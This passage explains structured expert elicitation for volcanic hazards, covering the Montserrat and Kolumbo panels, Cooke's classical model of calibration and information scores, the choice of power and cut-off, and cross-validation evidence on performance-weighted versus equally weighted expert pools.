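This works less well for probabilities. Aspinall distinguishes between whether it will rain tomorrow and the share of days at 20°C on which it rains. Anyone with weather records can measure the share and check an expert's range for it. But tomorrow it will either rain or not, and neither outcome can show that the chance was 30 percent. Likewise, if an expert gives a range of 1 to 10 percent for the probability of an eruption within thirty years, no later observation can show that the range was too narrow, as a measurement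 could for an ash column. The range still conveys how firmly the expert holds the middle value, and the risk simulation can use it.

The range also affects which single figure to give an official. In *Mean and percentile values of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation* (2025), by Bevilacqua and colleagues, the experts' combined answer for an eruption at Kolumbo within thirty years had a median of 0.7 percent and a range from 0.01 to 14 percent. The right figure for one overall chance is the mean, which must be above 1 percent because the part of the distribution above 14 percent adds at least 0.7 percentage points and the part between the median and 14 percent adds at least 0.3 more.

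Asking for the same quantity in another form is a useful check. At a second workshop, the organisers asked how long it would be until the next eruption from the main cone. The combined answer gave a 5 percent chance of an eruption within about 26 years. This is hard to reconcile with a median of 0.7 percent for the whole volcanic field over thirty years, although using the mean instead would narrow the gap.

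### Writing the seed questions

Seed questions are test questions that the analyst uses to score the experts. Aspinall describes the Montserrat set as small and written "in some urgency". The team wanted to test how well people reasoned about volcanic hazards rather than how much science they knew. One of Aspinall's two examples asked for the percentage of volcano deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows, and the other asked for the approximate published cost of a well-known evacuation.

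Few volcanologists would know either figure exactly, so a good answer required a sensible estimate and an honest range, much as the target questions did. But both questions were about the past, so neither tested whether someone could forecast what a volcano would do next. Asking for the dome's volume in a month's time would have tested that, but the team would have had to wait for the answer. Aspinall concedes that this kind of scoring is harder to justify for volcanic hazards than in fields such as meteorology.

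The team used the same set of questions for the next decade, which let it compare people who arrived years apart. But the observatory was small, and some of the answers may have spread over that time.

The Kolumbo organisers wrote twenty seed questions and had more time to fit them to the subject. They asked how many earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more had occurred within 30 km of the volcano in a century, what share of volcanic tsunamis came directly from undersea eruptions, and how high the 2022 Tonga tsunami had reached on an island 75 km away. Other questions were further from the targets. In one, the experts guessed what a computer model of falling ash had calculated in a particular run. In another, they estimated the ratio between the spreads of two chemical measurements in 24 samples of pumice. The method assumes that skill at such questions carries over to judging an eruption, as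 Aspinall acknowledges.

The organisers excluded one seed question as ambiguous. They asked how much sulphur dioxide the Tonga eruption released, but for comparison they gave a combined figure for gas and ash from one volcano and a figure for sulphur dioxide alone from another.

### The Antigua meeting

The scientists met in Antigua from 2 to 5 December 1997 for the first full assessment. According to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory, they and the risk specialists continued the work in the United Kingdom and on Montserrat. They discussed each question before answering it, so that everyone started from the same evidence. For example, before judging how much longer the eruption would last, they could consider that 167 past dome eruptions had lasted five years on average, and that at the current rate the volcano would need another three years to match the volume of its earlier dome eruptions.

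Each scientist then answered individually, and software weighted and combined the answers. If the answers were far apart, the group discussed the question again and could hold another round. Sometimes they found that somebody had misread the question or missed some evidence. The second discussion could reduce the disagreement or entrench it, and the scientists accepted either result.

The scientists also divided the work by specialism. A seismologist, for instance, considered whether a large Caribbean earthquake might occur during the eruption and how it would affect the volcano. Small groups brought their findings back to the whole meeting for criticism, which served as a quick peer review. When time ran out, the scientists settled some questions by open discussion, without the protection of individual polling, so the assessment's probabilities did not all come from the same procedure.

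### The Kolumbo workshops

The Kolumbo organisers followed much the same order with more time. According to *Workshops agendas, Kolumbo elicitation* (2025), by Bevilacqua and colleagues, the first workshop, on Santorini in May 2023, opened with an explanation of the method and then the seed questions. The scientific talks came afterwards, so they couldn't supply the seed answers. The experts answered the target questions on the second afternoon. The next morning the organisers presented the combined results, and the group criticised the results and decided which questions to ask again.

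At the second workshop, in Pisa that October, the organisers repeated 16 of the target questions and added five new ones. They also changed some wording, asking how far a gas cloud would travel south-west of the vent, towards Santorini, instead of west as in May.

The most serious misunderstanding was over a question about how much "eruptible magma" lay beneath Kolumbo. *Extended commentary of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation*, by Bevilacqua and colleagues, reports a feeling after the first answers that the experts had not all been answering the same question. They discussed the term and revised their answers, which came to about 2 cubic kilometres, with a range of 0.3 to 6.

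The experts gave a median chance of 58 percent that the next eruption would produce a current made largely of volcanic gas, but only 20 percent that it would involve a release of carbon dioxide. Bevilacqua and colleagues consider these almost the same question, because such a current would be mostly carbon dioxide. Both answers had ranges covering most of the scale from 0 to 100 percent, so neither median is very informative. The wording may have contributed, since the second question asked for the probability that a release "could" occur.

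Asking a question can also reveal that the answer could be measured. When the organisers asked how large an eruption outside the main cone would be, the team calculated the volumes of 19 cones in the area, which averaged 0.24 cubic kilometres. Several experts still gave ranges narrower than the spread of those volumes, but the experts' ranges differed enough from one another that the combined range was about right.

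The organisers also fed the answers into physical models, much as the Montserrat scientists had done. *Gas transport dynamics at Kolumbo submarine volcano* (2025) combines the elicited values with simulations of a gas cloud. It estimates that if a gas current forms in the next thirty years, the north-east coast of Thera has a 16 percent chance of hazardous exposure to carbon dioxide and a 17 percent chance of hazardous exposure to hydrogen sulphide.

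### Consensus, staff and cost

Aspinall cites a 1999 review that found that simple mathematical rules for combining experts' answers do better than methods that rely on the experts interacting, such as having a committee argue until it agrees on one number. The review found that a group usually does better than one expert, though sometimes its best member does better still. An agreed number also hides disagreement that the authorities may need to know about. At Kolumbo, most experts thought the 1650 eruption had begun quietly with a dome, but five thought it had begun with an explosion. Bevilacqua and colleagues did not expect more discussion to settle this, because the eruption had destroyed much of the evidence. Aspinall (2005), in *Performance-based expert judgement*, hopes that an expert who sees the combined figure will say "I can't argue with it", even if it isn't quite the number they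 would have chosen.

The scientists' answers were still not independent, because they had discussed the evidence together first, and a confident speaker can influence the whole room before anyone writes a number down. But if people answer without having heard the same evidence, some of their disagreement will come from not knowing facts that a colleague could have quickly supplied. Discussing the evidence first and answering alone seems a reasonable compromise, provided the chair keeps people from announcing their own numbers.

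Aspinall argues that many of the local technicians who took part at the observatory had more direct experience of the eruption than some visiting scientists. They were well placed to judge how the volcano had behaved from week to week, but probably less so to judge how stiff the magma was 5 km down. The seed questions could identify who gave ranges that reflected their uncertainty, but not which questions each person was qualified to answer. The Antigua meeting was narrower and brought together senior volcanologists.

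One practical objection to elicitation is the time it takes. According to Aspinall, such studies have used between four and fifty experts for a few hours to a week each, and have taken between one person-month and one person-year in total. During a volcanic crisis the team can compress the work, and on Montserrat it used elicitation to decide quickly on public alert levels. The team can do much of the preparation beforehand, including the seed questions.

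Experts can also take part remotely. *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (2022) describes a remote exercise in April 2021, in which 28 experts from nine countries considered an imaginary eruption of Piton de la Fournaise on the island of Réunion. The exercise was workable despite several difficulties. Because the eruption was imaginary, it could not show how people would cope with the same procedure when lives depended on it.

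Software has made it quicker to process experts' answers. Organisers used to copy dozens of questionnaires by hand from paper or email and run separate programs to score and combine them. At Pisa the experts wrote their answers on paper and then entered them into an online tool called ELICIPY. *Software-driven structured expert judgment* (Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026) presented a new version that handles several rounds and changes of wording more easily, and calculates an index of how far the experts agree on each question. Organisers can use a low score to find questions that people may have read differently or on which knowledge is poor. A high score is less informative, because experts who have all learned from the same few eruptions can agree on a wrong answer.

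## Scoring and weighting the experts

The classical model combines the experts' ranges into one distribution for each target question. The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores from the seed questions to get a weight, drops anyone below a cut-off, and takes the weighted average of the remaining experts' answers. The formulas here follow Cooke (2016), *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, which sets out the whole calculation.

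### The calibration score

An expert's 5, 50 and 95 percent values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these intervals, from lowest to highest, in the following shares, which are the same for every expert:

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst takes the N seed questions, counts how many true answers fell in each of the expert's intervals, and divides by N to get the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The discrepancy between the two sets of shares is:

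I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An interval that caught no answers adds nothing. The discrepancy is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and positive otherwise. The calibration score C is the chance that a mismatch at least this large would arise by luck if the expert were well calibrated:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2 × N × power × I(s, p))

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, whose distribution is the standard one for how far four counts stray from their expected values. The analyst chooses the power, a number from 0.1 to 1. At a power of 0.5, the calculation treats 20 questions as if they were 10, so the same deviation lowers an expert's score less.

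Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions and the true answers fall 5, 5, 6 and 4 in the four intervals. Nine of the 20 lie outside the ranges, when only about two should. The observed shares are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the discrepancy is:

0.25 ln 5 + 0.25 ln 0.556 + 0.30 ln 0.667 + 0.20 ln 4 = 0.411

At full power, 2 × 20 × 0.411 is 16.4. A chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 16.4 with probability about 0.0009, which is the expert's calibration score. The table gives the scores for this expert and four others.

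| True answers in each interval | What went wrong | Power 1 | Power 0.5 | Power 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | Four answers outside the ranges | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Ranges slightly too wide | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0, 5, 15, 0 | Middle values too low | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 5, 5, 6, 4 | Nine answers outside the ranges | 0.0009 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

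Missing four answers out of 20 lowers an expert's score only a little, which agrees with Aspinall's remark that three or four misses would be no cause for alarm. An expert whose ranges contain all 20 answers scores lower than one who misses four, because ranges meant to miss one answer in ten should miss about two in 20. An expert who misses none can even score badly if most of their best guesses are too low.

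Cooke stresses that the analyst uses the arithmetic of a hypothesis test to measure how well the evidence supports an expert's probabilities, not to reject the expert. A score of 0.0009 does not mean that the expert has a 0.09 percent chance of being right. The test assumes that each seed answer falls in its interval independently of the others, so an expert who makes one wrong assumption that affects five questions may be penalized five times. Cooke accepts this because the client wants experts who do not need to learn from their errors during the exercise.

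Aspinall's 2006 chapter, the usual reference for Montserrat, misprints the scoring formulas. It gives the same expression for both the discrepancy and the information score, with an extra division by n. If n is the number of intervals, the expert in the last row of the table would score 0.25 instead of 0.0009. An expert with perfect calibration would get no weight, because the chapter multiplies the calibration score by the same expression, which is zero for that expert. EXCALIBUR, the software the Montserrat team used, treats the two quantities separately, according to its manual, the *Glossary EXCALIBUR*.

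### The information score

An expert scored only on calibration could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The information score measures how narrow the ranges are compared with a flat background distribution.

For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's values, and the true answer if somebody knows it, and extends it by a fixed proportion at each end, usually 10 percent. The background distribution spreads probability evenly over this interval. (If answers differ by several factors of ten, the analyst spreads it evenly over the logarithms instead.) The analyst then gives each expert the flattest distribution that agrees with their three numbers, which puts 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the probability into the four intervals and spreads it evenly within each. If interval i takes up a fraction bᵢ of the background, the information score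 for that question is:

0.05 ln(0.05/b₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/b₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/b₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/b₄)

The expert's overall score is the average over the questions.

Suppose expert A gives 10, 15 and 27 km as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the height of an ash column, and expert B gives 12, 14 and 17 km. With a background range of 8.3 to 28.7 km, A's information score is 0.10 and B's is 1.0. If B had halved the width of the range by giving 13, 14 and 15.5 km, the score would have risen only to 1.6, because each halving adds roughly 0.6 however narrow the range already is.

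Experts can raise their information scores by writing three numbers close together, whether or not the numbers are right. The score also depends on the other experts, so scores from different studies aren't comparable. For example, another expert who gave a range from 2 to 80 km would stretch the background and raise the scores of A and B by similar amounts, which would bring the ratio of their scores closer to 1.

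### From scores to a pooled answer

The weight of expert e is the product of the two scores, provided the calibration score reaches a cut-off α:

wₑ = Cₑ × Infₑ if Cₑ ≥ α, and wₑ = 0 otherwise

Calibration influences this product far more than information does. Aspinall reports that with 20 seed questions and ten experts, calibration scores can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three. Information therefore mainly separates experts whose calibration is similar.

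The analyst pools the experts' distributions fₑ for each target question in proportion to their weights:

f = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ...) / (w₁ + w₂ + ...)

Cooke calls the result the "decision maker", a confusing name on Montserrat, where the governments made the decisions. It is a synthetic expert with a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question, including the seeds, so the analyst can score it like a member of the panel.

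The pool averages the experts' probabilities, not the three numbers each expert gives. *Expert Elicitation*, a summer school lecture (Aspinall 2013), illustrates this with two experts weighted 0.3 and 0.7. For each possible value, the analyst adds 0.3 times the first expert's probability that the answer lies below it to 0.7 times the second's. If the experts' ranges do not overlap, the pooled distribution has two peaks and covers both ranges. Averaging their numbers would instead give a range in between, where neither expert expects the answer to be.

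To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different levels, pools the experts who remain at each one, and scores the resulting decision maker on the seed questions. The analyst then picks the level at which the decision maker has the highest product of calibration and information. This often leaves out experts with good scores. Cooke and Goossens, who review 45 panels in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, write that "zero weight does not mean zero value". In their view, the remaining experts already supply what an excluded expert knows, and the analyst can use the excluded experts to check how much the answer depends on who took part.

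An unrestricted computer search could find weights that score better still. Cooke and Goossens rejected this because such weights do not generally reflect how well each person did. In a study of Dutch office rents, three portfolio managers had calibration scores of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.02. Combining the first and third would have given a better decision maker than any combination the rules allowed. But any cut-off low enough to include the third manager also includes the second, so the first received all the weight.

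In a variant called item weights, the analyst uses an expert's information score on each question instead of the average. An expert who knows little about one question can then give a wide range and lose influence only on that question. This works only if experts know where their knowledge is weak, and Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that the method improves with training.

Full optimisation gave one expert all the weight in 15 of the 45 panels, including both panels from Montserrat. One of these had 11 experts and eight seed questions. The other, a follow-up at the observatory, had 77 people and only five seed questions. The expert who received all the weight among the 77 had a calibration score of 0.6084, which is what the formula gives someone who missed one question out of five and had the other four true answers split evenly above and below their middle value.

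Five questions are very few for choosing one person out of 77. Someone whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only half the time would still have about a 19 percent chance of getting at least four of five answers inside them, compared with 0.6 percent for at least 16 of 20. In a group of 77, several such people would probably get through, and their narrow ranges would then give them high information scores. The formula is also only approximate for so few questions. Even the result closest to the expected shares, with all five true answers inside the ranges and split two and three around the middle values, scores only 0.74.

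### Why honesty pays in the long run

A scoring system that people can exploit would be worse than none, because an expert who wants a particular evacuation might misstate the probabilities. Some natural-looking rules reward dishonest answers. Suppose a scientist believes there is a 60 percent chance that the dome will collapse this month, and the analyst awards points equal to the probability the scientist gave to whatever happens. An honest answer earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points on average, while an answer of 100 percent earns 0.60. If the analyst instead deducts the square of the error, the honest answer loses 0.24 points on average and the answer of 100 percent loses 0.40. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if stating one's true belief gives a better expected score than any other answer.

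The classical model has this property only in the long run, and only for a whole set of answers taken together. If an expert gives honest ranges and is right about how often they contain the truth, the observed shares approach the expected ones as the questions accumulate. I then shrinks as N grows, so 2 × N × I stays about the same size and the calibration score averages about 0.5 however many questions there are. If the ranges are too narrow, I settles above zero and 2 × N × I keeps growing, so the score falls. An expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time would typically score about 0.10 after 20 questions, 0.006 after 40, and one in a million after 100, a drop that no plausible gain in information would offset.

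Both Cooke and the *Glossary EXCALIBUR* state that the weights are strictly proper, in this long-run sense, only if the cut-off is above zero. The cut-off stops experts from gaining weight by giving extremely narrow ranges, because an expert with a very low calibration score gets no weight, whatever their information score. The theory doesn't specify the level of the cut-off, so the analyst can choose it by optimisation.

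The guarantee means little for a test with five questions. An expert whose middle values are sound and whose 90 percent ranges contain the true value 90 percent of the time would average about 0.5 for calibration. If the same expert widened the ranges until they always contained the true value, the average would rise to about 0.59, though the information score would fall. An expert could hardly plan this in a crisis, but the formula slightly favours overly wide ranges on short tests.

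A more serious limit is that the analyst scores only the seed answers. A scientist who wanted to keep a village open could answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then understate the danger in the target questions without any sign of it in the weights. The procedure records every expert's answers, so a colleague on Montserrat could have compared the forecasts with events six months later, but the scoring rule includes no such check.

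### The Montserrat scientists and the power setting

More than seventy scientists and technical staff took the Montserrat test, and Aspinall plotted their scores with the optimisation switched off so that nobody was cut. At full power, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. At a power of 0.5 the ratio was 174 to 1, and at 0.33 it was 27 to 1.

The follow-up panel of 77 looks like the same group, and its five questions are enough to produce ratios of this kind. A person with the best possible result gets a calibration score of 0.74, while one who misses all five questions, with three true answers below the ranges and two above, gets 0.00004. The ratio is about 20,000 to 1, falling to about 100 to 1 at half power and about 18 to 1 at a power of 0.33. Differences in information could account for the rest.

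With weights in a ratio of 48,000 to 1, the lowest-scoring people have almost no influence on the result. Reducing their influence this much because of a handful of hastily written questions would have defeated one purpose of polling the whole monitoring team. Aspinall says that people who commission an elicitation often doubt that the test is valid for their problem, as happened on Montserrat, and that they usually find a narrower spread of weights easier to accept. According to his 2005 slides, the volcano work typically used a low power to constrain the range of weights.

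There is also a good statistical case for lowering the power. If five questions cannot reliably tell a careful expert from a lucky one, a ratio of 48,000 to 1 greatly overstates what the test has shown. But lowering the power is a crude correction, because the chi-squared calculation already accounts for the number of questions and there is no particular reason to choose 0.33.

Lowering the power had a cost, which was a less informative answer. The decision maker's calibration score hardly changed, but its ranges became wider, and its overall score fell compared with those of the best individuals. A small example gives an idea of the effect. Expert B, who gave 12, 14 and 17 km for the ash column, has perfect calibration on 20 seeds. Expert C gives 20, 22 and 25 km and has the 5, 5, 6, 4 result from the table above. Their information scores are equal. The pooled answers are:

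| Power | Weight of expert C | 5 percent value | 50 percent value | 95 percent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent | 12.0 km | 14.0 km | 17.2 km |
| 0.5 | 4 percent | 12.0 km | 14.1 km | 21.4 km |
| 0.33 | 12.5 percent | 12.0 km | 14.5 km | 23.4 km |

The middle value barely moves, but the upper limit rises by more than 6 km. By the fourth-root rule for ash columns, a 23.4 km column needs an explosion more than three times as intense as a 17.2 km column does. Aspinall considers the wider range a merit because it conservatively represents the whole group's uncertainty. That is reasonable if C has noticed something B has missed. If C is just overconfident, the authorities get a wider range than the evidence supports. They also get a higher estimate of risk, because deadly events are in the upper tail.

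According to Cooke, switching off the optimisation amounts to setting the cut-off to zero, which gives up the formal guarantee that honest answers earn the most weight. With only five questions, that guarantee was worth little anyway.

A very low power brings back a problem that adjusting the power was partly meant to solve. As the number of seed questions grows, the calibration scores of all imperfect experts fall, and early versions of the software could not distinguish scores below about one in ten thousand. Experts below that limit then differed only in information, so those who gave the narrowest ranges got the most weight. Reducing the power raises the scores above the limit. But if the analyst reduces it too far, all the scores approach 1, and differences in weight again depend mainly on information. At the lowest setting, 0.1, the expert with nine misses in 20 has a calibration score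 of 0.65 and would outweigh a perfectly calibrated colleague with an information score only 1.6 times as high as the colleague's. At 0.33, it would have to be seven times as high, which seldom happens.

### Who chooses the settings

No theorem determines the power. Aspinall calls it strictly a modelling parameter and thinks the analyst can and should choose it. Cooke recommends lowering it for the narrower purpose of comparing two studies with different numbers of seed questions on equal terms.

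In a British study of ageing dams, Aspinall and a colleague chose the settings with the people who had commissioned the work. They first required that all eleven engineers keep some weight and that the highest weight be at most a hundred times the lowest. They then tried a stricter version, in which at least six of the eleven had to keep some weight. The results were mostly similar. For one question the two versions gave middle values of 987 and 1,470, a small difference given that both ranges ran from a few tens to more than 20,000. Other studies have raised the cut-off until the decision maker scored as well as the best individual. After sixteen years of elicitations on Montserrat, Aspinall (2013) still listed the choice between optimised weights, weights that keep a quorum of experts, and equal weights as an open issue in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*.

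This is hard to reconcile with one of the main claims for the method, Cooke and Goossens's statement that nobody can tweak the performance measures "for extra-scientific expediency". The claim is true of the counts of hits and misses, but the weights also depend on the power and the cut-off, and analysts have set both to get a result that clients would accept. Cooke and Goossens mention an early study of space debris in which the analysts chose the effective number of seed questions to make the decision maker score as well as possible, a practice they have since abandoned.

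The adjustment on Montserrat at least moved towards including more people and showing more uncertainty, and anyone with the experts' answers can repeat the calculation at another setting. To remove the suspicion, an analyst could fix the power and the cut-off before looking at the target answers, and publish the results at two or three settings. If the probability of a collapse towards a village is the same at all of them, the choice of setting doesn't matter for decisions about that village. If it changes a great deal, the authorities should know that the probability depends on a few people whose weights rest on very few questions.

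## Whether weighting experts by test questions improves the answers

The obvious alternative to Cooke's weights is to weight every expert equally. This needs no seed questions, leaves the analyst no settings to adjust and gives every expert a say. Weighting by performance is therefore worth the extra work only if it gives better answers. Analysts can seldom check directly whether it does, because they mostly ask experts about things that nobody will observe soon.

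The seed questions do have known answers, so researchers have used them to compare performance weights with equal weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects from airport safety to invasive carp in Lake Erie. Performance weights gave the pooled answers a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and the typical score was 3.4 times as high.

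This comparison makes the method look better than it is because it tests the weights on the same questions used to set them. Suppose 77 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. The best of them will almost certainly get at least eight right. An analyst who gave that person all the weight would do well on those ten tosses but could expect to do no better than chance on the next ten.

### Testing on questions that did not set the weights

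Cross-validation avoids this by splitting the seeds. The analyst calculates the weights from some of them, the training set, and scores the pooled answer on the rest. Ten seeds can be split into eight for training and two for testing in 45 ways, and the analyst averages the scores over all of them.

The weights are erratic if too few questions are used for training, and the scores are crude if too few are left for testing. With two questions left for testing, the calibration score can take only five values, from 0.007 if both answers lie beyond the same end of the ranges to 0.94 if both lie inside, one on each side of the middle value. Colson and Cooke used 80 percent of the questions for training because the weights then resemble those of the full study.

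On this test, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. The typical advantage fell from 3.4 times to 1.4 times. The 80 percent split was among the most favourable to performance weights. With only 20 percent of the seeds used for training, they did better in 19 studies, which could easily be chance, but they did better in at least 22 at every split that used half or more of the seeds for training.

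*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better in 42 of the studies, typically by a factor of 1.6. Assuming the older results did not change, they did better in all sixteen of the newer studies.

The weighted pool's whole advantage came from narrower ranges. In the 33 studies, it had about twice the information score of the equal-weight pool, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Its calibration was worse, with an average score of 0.43 over the 49 studies, against 0.54 for equal weights. On a two-question test, a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.56, and one whose 90 percent ranges contained the truth only three times in four would average about 0.43. The shortfall is smaller in studies with more test questions, but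 the weighted ranges were probably somewhat too narrow.

Whether it is worth accepting a lower calibration score for more information depends on the decision. In the combined score, doubling the information makes up for halving the calibration score. Cooke devised that measure and co-wrote both studies. An official deciding whether people may return to a village might prefer wide ranges that contain the true value as often as stated.

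Another measure is how close the middle value comes to the truth. Colson and Cooke report that Justin Eggstaff and colleagues found the weighted pool closer in 74 percent of 75 million test predictions. Those predictions reuse the same 62 studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

Most of the gain in accuracy may come from pooling the experts' full distributions, which is simpler than weighting experts by performance. When Cooke and colleagues compared ways of producing a single best estimate, averaging the experts' middle values did worst. Pooling their full distributions with equal weights cut the typical error by about a third. Performance weights cut it by 39 percent, but that figure is biased in their favor because the same test questions had set the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had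 tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200, but the average of their middle values was 533 because a few very high guesses pulled it up. The middle values of the pooled distributions, weighted or not, were close to 200.

### The dispute over the tests

Clemen (2008) began the argument about cross-validation in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asking whether the weights reward honesty on each question and how the method performs on questions that were not used to set them. Cooke (2008) called the second question the most important issue Clemen had raised. Clemen left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be luck.

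Cooke objects that this test is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. An analyst who weights the experts by how well they predicted all ten tosses gives them equal weight, so the pool gives heads 50 percent. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The pool then gives tails only 32 percent, and the analyst tests it on the omitted tail. Leaving out a head favours the second expert by the same ratio, so the pool does badly every time.

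The example is limited evidence because it fixes the result at five heads and five tails. Across all the sequences a fair coin could produce, leaving out one toss gives the right average score for weights based on nine tosses. Some bias may remain for the calibration score, which judges a whole set of answers at once. Colson and Cooke also complain that removing a single seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. That is a reason to distrust both the leave-one-out test and weights that depend so much on one question.

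Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the leave-one-out test to more studies. Performance weights were significantly better across 28 studies, but the difference was no longer significant when Lin and Cheng (2009) extended the comparison to 40 in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*. Cooke checked the figures from the earlier analysis and could not match six of the 28 studies to any in his database. For a study of space debris, Lin and Cheng had a combined score of 0.000006, while the published figure was 0.25. Some of the published figures came from old software that also had faults.

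Both of the later studies used Eggstaff's program, the only one that anyone had checked thoroughly against Cooke's software. Even in that program, the checkers found and corrected a few errors. The data are public, so someone with no stake in the method could repeat the whole analysis, which would be more useful than another round of comments.

### Are some experts really better?

Equal weighting would be the sensible choice if experts differed only by luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested whether they do by randomly reassigning the answers to each seed question among the same number of imaginary experts. This scrambling spread a consistently poor expert's bad answers across the panel. If the real differences were luck, the real panel should look like any of the scrambled ones.

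Researchers shuffled the answers among the experts in each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 20 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled versions. Luck would produce only two or three such panels. The differences between experts are therefore real in most panels, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about one in five the experts may be equally good or equally bad. About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed a conventional test of calibration.

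The evidence that scores reflected more than luck was strongest for the worst experts. This suggests that test questions are better at identifying experts whose ranges deserve little trust than at identifying the best one.

Rejecting luck as the explanation for differences in experts' scores does not show that weighting by those scores beats equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Experts can differ a great deal while a short test measures the differences so badly that the resulting weights make the combined answer worse. Economists often find that a plain average of forecasts does about as well as one weighted by past errors, because the weights contain errors too.

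### Few seeds, unstable weights and excluded experts

Colson and Cooke found no relation between the number of seed questions and the advantage of performance weights. This is reassuring for a study with eight or ten, but it is little evidence about shorter tests, because none of their panels had fewer than seven. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists the panels in the larger collection, almost half of which had exactly ten seed questions.

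The weights can be unstable even with 16 test questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level with 20 experts, the 16 questions could be split in 560 ways into 13 for training and three left out. Eight experts received weight in at least one split. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% of the total, depending on which three questions the split left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

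This is awkward for an authority, which receives only one set of weights. Cooke's reply to Clemen describes a partial remedy, in which the analyst removes seed questions and experts one at a time and recalculates the answer to see how much it depends on each one.

Giving most of a panel zero weight does not usually make the answers to seed questions worse, provided someone on the panel is very good. Performance weights had their largest advantage, about 2.0 times, in the studies where one expert received all the weight, compared with 1.4 times in the others. The quality of that expert mattered most. The advantage was 2.1 times where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times where it was below. Zero weights can still make experts less willing to take part and reduce the public's trust in the result, and cross-validation measures neither.

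### From seed questions to the real ones

All of this evidence compares seeds with other seeds. A scientist who misunderstood how to give a range, or was exhausted that morning, would do badly on all the seeds, and this would appear as a real difference in the scrambling test. Cooke and colleagues concede that the results might not extend to the target questions if the causes of good and bad scores are confined to the session with the seeds.

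The best evidence that skill on test questions carries over to the real ones comes from cases where the real questions were eventually settled. Colson and Cooke cite a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Philip Tetlock's team won after using results to select a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people, in effect giving zero weight to the other 98 percent. But the forecasters answered many questions of the same kind before and after selection, so the tournament supports weighting by performance only when the test questions resemble the real ones.

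A panel's organisers can make the test questions more like the target questions. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing each target as an experiment that would be possible in principle, then looking for similar measurements that somebody has made but not yet published. In the ice sheet study, the team spent longer agreeing on the best test questions than writing them. This reduces the doubt about whether performance on the test questions carries over to the targets, but cannot remove it, because no such measurement exists for the targets.

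### What this means for Montserrat

Colson and Cooke left the Montserrat panels out of the 33 studies because largely the same people took part repeatedly, and their analysis treats panels as independent. Cross-validation would have shown little anyway. With five test questions, using 80 percent to set the weights leaves only one to check them, so the calibration score can only be 0.66 or 0.11, depending on whether the answer falls inside the stated range.

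Three of the 33 studies were about volcanoes. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights.

| Subject | Experts | Seeds | Ratio on the seeds that set the weights | Ratio in cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, Italy | 14 | 16 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| Fissure eruptions in Iceland | 14 | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Tristan da Cunha, South Atlantic | 18 | 17 | 20 | 2.6 |

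Performance weights looked better in all three studies, but they did worse in two of them when the analysts tested them on other questions. Three studies are too few to show that volcanologists are a special case, and performance weights apparently did better in all three of the sixteen newer studies that were also about volcanoes. Still, the evidence from volcanology is weaker than the overall count suggests.

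The Montserrat test questions, such as the one on volcano deaths, were also unusually unlike the judgments they were used to weight. Meteorologists can use a colleague's score on past rain forecasts to weight the next one, which helps explain why Aspinall finds the scoring easier to justify in meteorology. He narrowed the spread of weights, which limits the damage if the test is misleading but is not evidence that the test works.

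Given what the scrambling test found about poor experts, the analysts could reasonably use the Montserrat test questions to reduce the influence of people whose ranges were badly wrong, but not to single out one expert. Equal weights would also have been defensible. They need no further work from the experts, so the analysts could have shown the equally weighted probabilities beside the weighted ones each time.

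## Turning event probabilities into risk to people

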